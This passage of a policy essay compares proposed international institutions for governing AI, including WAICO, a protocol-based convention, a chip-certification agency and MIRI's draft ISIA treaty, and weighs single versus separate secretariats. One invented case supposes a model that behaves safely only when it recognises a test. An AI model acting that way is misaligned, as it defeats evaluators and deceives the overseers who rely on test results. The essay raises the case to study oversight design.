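China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The published decision is one sentence long and contains no reservations. Three days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first country to ratify and that members were still setting up the organisation. On 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government had since accepted the agreement by decree and told its foreign ministry to notify China.

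It is unclear whether the agreement is now in force. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's decree. The date seems more likely to be the decree's, unless the agreement needs very few ratifications.

WAICO's first ratification came less than four months after signature, which is quick for a treaty, but its members apparently give up very little. Xinhua reported that membership would not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

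WAICO's first priority is to help countries build their own AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. According to Russia's government, WAICO also aims to make technical standards more compatible and support open-source software. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hopes membership will help Russian products sell abroad. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, does list safe and ethical AI among WAICO's aims. WAICO's work covers only civilian uses of AI, according to the Kazakh legal site Zakon.kz.

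In the invented example, WAICO would therefore do the work of the access fund and perhaps help with common standards. It would be poorly suited to model evaluation, which needs to stay separate from promotion. Its members could add a safety agreement later, but some governments may have joined because it promised few constraints.

Funding could also be a problem. If WAICO's first 29 signatories divided its budget by the UN scale with no ceiling, China would owe more than three-quarters of it. China's UN rate is about 20%, and the next largest are Russia's at about 2.1% and Brazil's at about 1.4%. A 22% ceiling would shift most of the bill to countries with much smaller economies. Whatever the formal rule, China will probably have to pay for most of WAICO, and it is already the initiator, host and depositary. Zambia, a founding member, has already complained about funding for the UN's AI dialogue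 and may have to raise the subject at WAICO too.

### A stronger WAICO on paper

Eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang, a postdoctoral researcher in law at Sun Yat-sen University, described a far more powerful WAICO in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). This version would set binding safety standards, monitor whether members met them and settle disputes. States would begin with a framework convention and add protocols as they agreed on more.

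Huang's proposal would give two subsidiary bodies their own protocols and voting rules. One, the Frontier Model Evaluation Facility, closely matches the invented agreement on model evaluation. The other, the Compute Resource Consortium, is nothing like the invented compute agreement, because its name and the rest of the proposal suggest that it would share computing power rather than inspect data centres. Huang wants WAICO to monitor compliance, but the proposal has no separate inspectorate. It also leaves military AI to other treaties, though inspectors could not easily tell which part of a data centre was doing military work.

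Both bodies would be "accountable to the governing council", but the proposal does not say whether the council would approve their budgets or only receive an annual report from each. The parties to each protocol would stay in charge if the council only received reports, but if it also approved budgets, governments that had refused a protocol could cut off its funding. One sentence like the International Energy Agency's budget rule would settle this by requiring only the participants to agree to the budget.

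Huang borrows a useful idea about liability from the International Space Station, whose partners agree not to sue one another for damage. Countries that ran a joint testing facility could make the same promise, so that damage to one institute's equipment did not lead to a lawsuit. But the most expensive loss would be the theft of a company's model, and the company would not be a partner bound by the promise. The facility could ask developers to waive their claims before testing, but few would do so willingly.

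The treaty on civil aviation would be a better model. It requires a country that departs from an international standard to notify the aviation agency. An AI protocol could require the same notice from parties that opt out of a new test, so that the others would at least know whose results did not include it.

The proposal would also give affected communities, AI developers and governments an equal voice in an advisory council. Huang presents this as an adaptation of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Each ILO country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, so governments hold half the votes, whereas Huang describes each group as having one vote. An equal split would therefore give developers a larger share of the vote than employers have in the ILO, though the council would only give advice.

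Richer members would pay into a Technology Transfer Fund, but the proposal contains no rule for dividing the ordinary budget. It also does not specify who would employ the evaluators or whether the two subsidiary bodies could sign contracts in their own names.

### The framework convention of 2024

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier proposal for a convention with protocols, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The convention's three goals were to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future.

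The first two goals fit protocols fairly well. A protocol on benefits could create something like the access fund, and protocols on risk could cover incidents, tests and inspections. A willing group of states could adopt any of these first. The third goal is harder to separate and belongs in the convention itself, because a rule about who takes part in global decisions has little value if only 15 states accept it.

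The proposal mainly covers what states should agree on and how quickly they could do so. Negotiators would still have to decide who would employ the staff, which bodies could sign contracts and how members would share the costs.

Parts of the design are now out of date. In 2024 there was no UN scientific panel on AI, no annual UN dialogue and no WAICO. A convention that covers both benefits and risks can offer poorer countries help with AI in return for accepting safety duties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. WAICO now offers help with AI without the safety duties. If it delivers that help, a safety convention will have to offer something better, such as access to the best testing laboratories or early warnings about attacks.

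But the basic idea has gained support since 2024, because Singapore is interested in a convention, and a government's interest matters more than another research paper. Singapore's foreign minister did not propose any protocols, so the 2024 design is still more specific than the official one.

### An agency, a chip agreement and an allied project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2025) combines national laws with three international arrangements. An International AI Agency would monitor whether each country regulated its frontier developers properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in a joint project with companies.

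The chip agreement would not need a large staff of its own, because customs and export-control officials in the chip-making countries would enforce it. The agency would supply the certificates, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency supplies inspectors for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three arrangements could have different members, and the allied project could start with very few.

This design gives governments an unusually strong reason to join. Most countries cannot make advanced chips, so a government that wants a national data centre has to import them. A threat to withhold chips is therefore much more persuasive than a lost vote at a conference.

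It works less well on the two leading powers. The United States designs most of these chips, and China is developing its own to depend less on imports. Under the plan, Washington would also have to let a foreign agency's certificate determine whom American companies may sell to. The present administration rejects global governance of AI. A future one might accept it, but the design could not be adopted until then.

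Another difficulty is that a chip agreement open only to states would leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, and China would object to its joining a treaty as a state. The agreement would need a clause like the one that let Taiwan join the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

The allied governments would also have a conflict of interest, because they would build the most powerful models while deciding, through the chip agreement, which other countries could buy the hardware to compete. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or a large technology company. That may be true, but governments outside the alliance would compare it with having their own project. The agency could reduce their suspicion by inspecting the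 allied project under the same rules as any other project, with inspectors from outside the alliance.

### Four institutions and one agency

The last two designs take nearly opposite approaches. In July 2023 Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Robert Trager of Oxford University, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They listed the tasks governments might want to carry out together and grouped them under four kinds of institution.

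- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts to agreement on opportunities and risks, as the UN's climate panel does.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they did.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would give more countries access to advanced models.
- An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and supply them with computing power and models to study.

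The opposite design is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The treaty would ban using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times that many, so the cap would rule out anything like today's frontier models.

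The draft gives all the work to one agency, the ISIA. Its single technical secretariat would have divisions for tasks such as tracking chips, checking what they are used for and controlling dangerous research. The draft has no protocols that a government could join separately.

The table compares all six designs. "Open" means that the published material leaves the matter to negotiators or does not describe it.

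| Design | Narrower agreements | Who employs the staff | Legal personality | Who pays | Can some states go first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as signed (2026) | None announced | WAICO, presumably | Probably its own | Open | 38 have signed, but rules for smaller groups are open |
| WAICO with protocols (2026) | Evaluation facility, compute consortium | Open | Open for the two bodies | Richer members for the technology fund, otherwise open | Yes, through protocols |
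| Framework convention (2024) | Protocols on benefits and risks | Open | Open | Open | Yes, through protocols |
| Agency, chips and allied project (2025) | Three linked arrangements | The agency and the project separately, with national officials for chips | Open | Governments, and companies in the project | Yes, if they include the chip-makers |
| Four institutions (2023) | None, as each institution is separate | Each institution, presumably | Open | Open | Yes, in each institution |
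| ISIA (2025) | None | One technical secretariat | The agency | The parties | Only by accepting the whole treaty |

The designs in the table are weakest on legal personality and funding. That is understandable in a short proposal, but both can determine whether a design works. The ISIA, for example, would have to pay for far more inspectors than any of the other bodies.

### What a single secretariat does well

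Tracking chips shows why MIRI put everything in one body. In an invented example, factories report sending 100,000 advanced chips to one country. Inspectors count 80,000 in its declared data centres, and customs records show that traders resold 12,000 abroad. The remaining 8,000 are missing.

Nobody can find the gap without all three sets of records. If a trade body held the factory reports, an inspectorate the counts and national officials the customs papers, each set could look complete to its readers.

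Even a fairly small gap would matter under this treaty. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for a large training run, the 8,000 missing chips would together perform about 3.2 × 10^18 operations a second. They could reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about 310,000 seconds, or less than four days. An office that waited a month for another organisation to answer a letter would learn of the violation far too late.

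A single secretariat also makes it clear who is responsible. If the ISIA missed the 8,000 chips, its head could not blame another institution. Inspectors would have one set of immunities and one confidentiality agreement with each company, which is simpler for the companies too.

### What breaks it

All of this depends on governments accepting the whole treaty. If a single treaty contained every duty in the invented example, it would have at most 15 parties, and the other 45 governments would lose an incident system they were willing to join. The ISIA could have even fewer parties, because they would also have to accept a training cap and limits on research.

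No government has publicly backed anything close to this. Even the leaders who called for an international institution in September did not ask for a halt, and President Trump promised the same month never to "stifle" AI. The design is far too demanding for the governments of 2026, but having a draft ready could save time if a government changed its mind after a disaster.

The secretariat would also hold an unusual number of secrets in one place. Its files would show where the chips are, what companies do with them and which lines of research the agency considers most dangerous. A spy in the research division would learn what rival laboratories should try next. The agency could keep each division's files on a separate system, as the invented compute inspectorate would, but that would make it harder to combine records, and combining them was the reason for having one secretariat.

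Having one Director-General over all the divisions is also a weak point. A government that wanted to stop an inspection would need to pressure only one person, and the dismissal of José Bustani from the chemical weapons organisation shows that governments may go as far as removing that person. Separating the divisions' reporting lines would help a little. The shared budget would be equally vulnerable, since a dispute over research controls could delay the salaries of staff who count chips.

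MIRI has a serious reply to the complaint about membership, because its researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wherever it was built. If they are right, a treaty that 60 countries obeyed and one leading developer ignored would fail completely, so making it easy for countries to stay out of the difficult parts is no advantage. For the same reason, the draft would let parties act against a dangerous project in a country that had not joined.

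The reply is consistent, but it applies only to a ban. A warning that AI agents have broken into a hospital's network helps every country that receives it, even if the United States and China never send one. MIRI could keep its single treaty for chips and training and let other states join an incident system run by the same secretariat. The design would still serve nearly all of its purpose, and the agency would get reports from countries where it had no inspectors.

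### What separate institutions do well

The design by Ho and colleagues has already been partly tested, because governments have built parts of it without following an overall plan. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel now does much of what the Commission would have done, as does the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's co-authors. National AI safety institutes, which first met as an international network in November 2024, carry out some of the Safety Project's research. WAICO overlaps with the Collaborative, though it has not announced a plan to build or buy frontier models for its members.

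These bodies started at different times and with different members, which a single treaty would not have allowed. A dispute over one body also need not disrupt the others. For example, the safety institutes kept testing models after the United States voted against the Panel's members.

Separation also protects staff from colleagues with different interests. Scientists who write a risk assessment would not share a boss with officials who need a government to approve the next budget. Companies could help pay for the Collaborative without funding the people who check their models. A single agency would need elaborate internal rules to achieve the same separation, and staff would have to trust future heads to keep those rules.

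### What breaks them

The Governance Organization, which would set standards and might check compliance, is the only one of the four institutions that still has no real counterpart. It is also the only one that would clearly restrict what governments and companies do. When institutions are separate, states can start with the ones they find appealing and never set up the rest. Three years is too short to prove that states will never set up the Governance Organization, but WAICO's 38 signatures in its first months suggest that they are more enthusiastic about institutions that restrict them less.

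Separate institutions also have trouble passing on urgent information. Suppose, in another invented case, that researchers at the Safety Project discover on Monday that a model behaves safely only when it recognises a test. On Tuesday the Governance Organization approves the model, and on Wednesday the Collaborative offers it to 20 countries. The researchers could not share their result with either body without the developer's permission, because the developer had given them access under a confidentiality agreement with the Safety Project, which is legally separate from the other two.

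Duplicate offices also cost money, though far less than testing and inspections. The shortage of specialists would be a bigger problem than the cost of offices. If only a few hundred people in the world can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for AI developers, four institutions would compete for the same applicants.

Ho and colleagues could answer that they grouped tasks into models according to what they thought one kind of institution could do well, and did not insist on four separate organizations. Governments could still combine two of the four. For instance, a Governance Organization that included the Safety Project would have known about the failed test on Monday. But it might find it harder to recruit independent researchers, who may not want to work for a regulator.

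They could also answer the first objection by having the Collaborative supply models only to countries that met the Governance Organization's standards. This idea was promising in 2023, but it is weaker now that WAICO offers help with few conditions and anyone can download fairly capable open models. It could still work for the newest models, which developers do not make openly available, and for the expensive computing power needed to run them.

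The four institutions could solve the information problem more easily than by merging. Each could promise in its founding text to send the others any evidence of serious danger within 24 hours, and put a matching exception in every confidentiality agreement. The notice could leave out trade secrets, like the one proposed for the invented inspectors. The institutions would have to agree on what counts as serious before the first case, because a developer's lawyers would dispute it afterwards.
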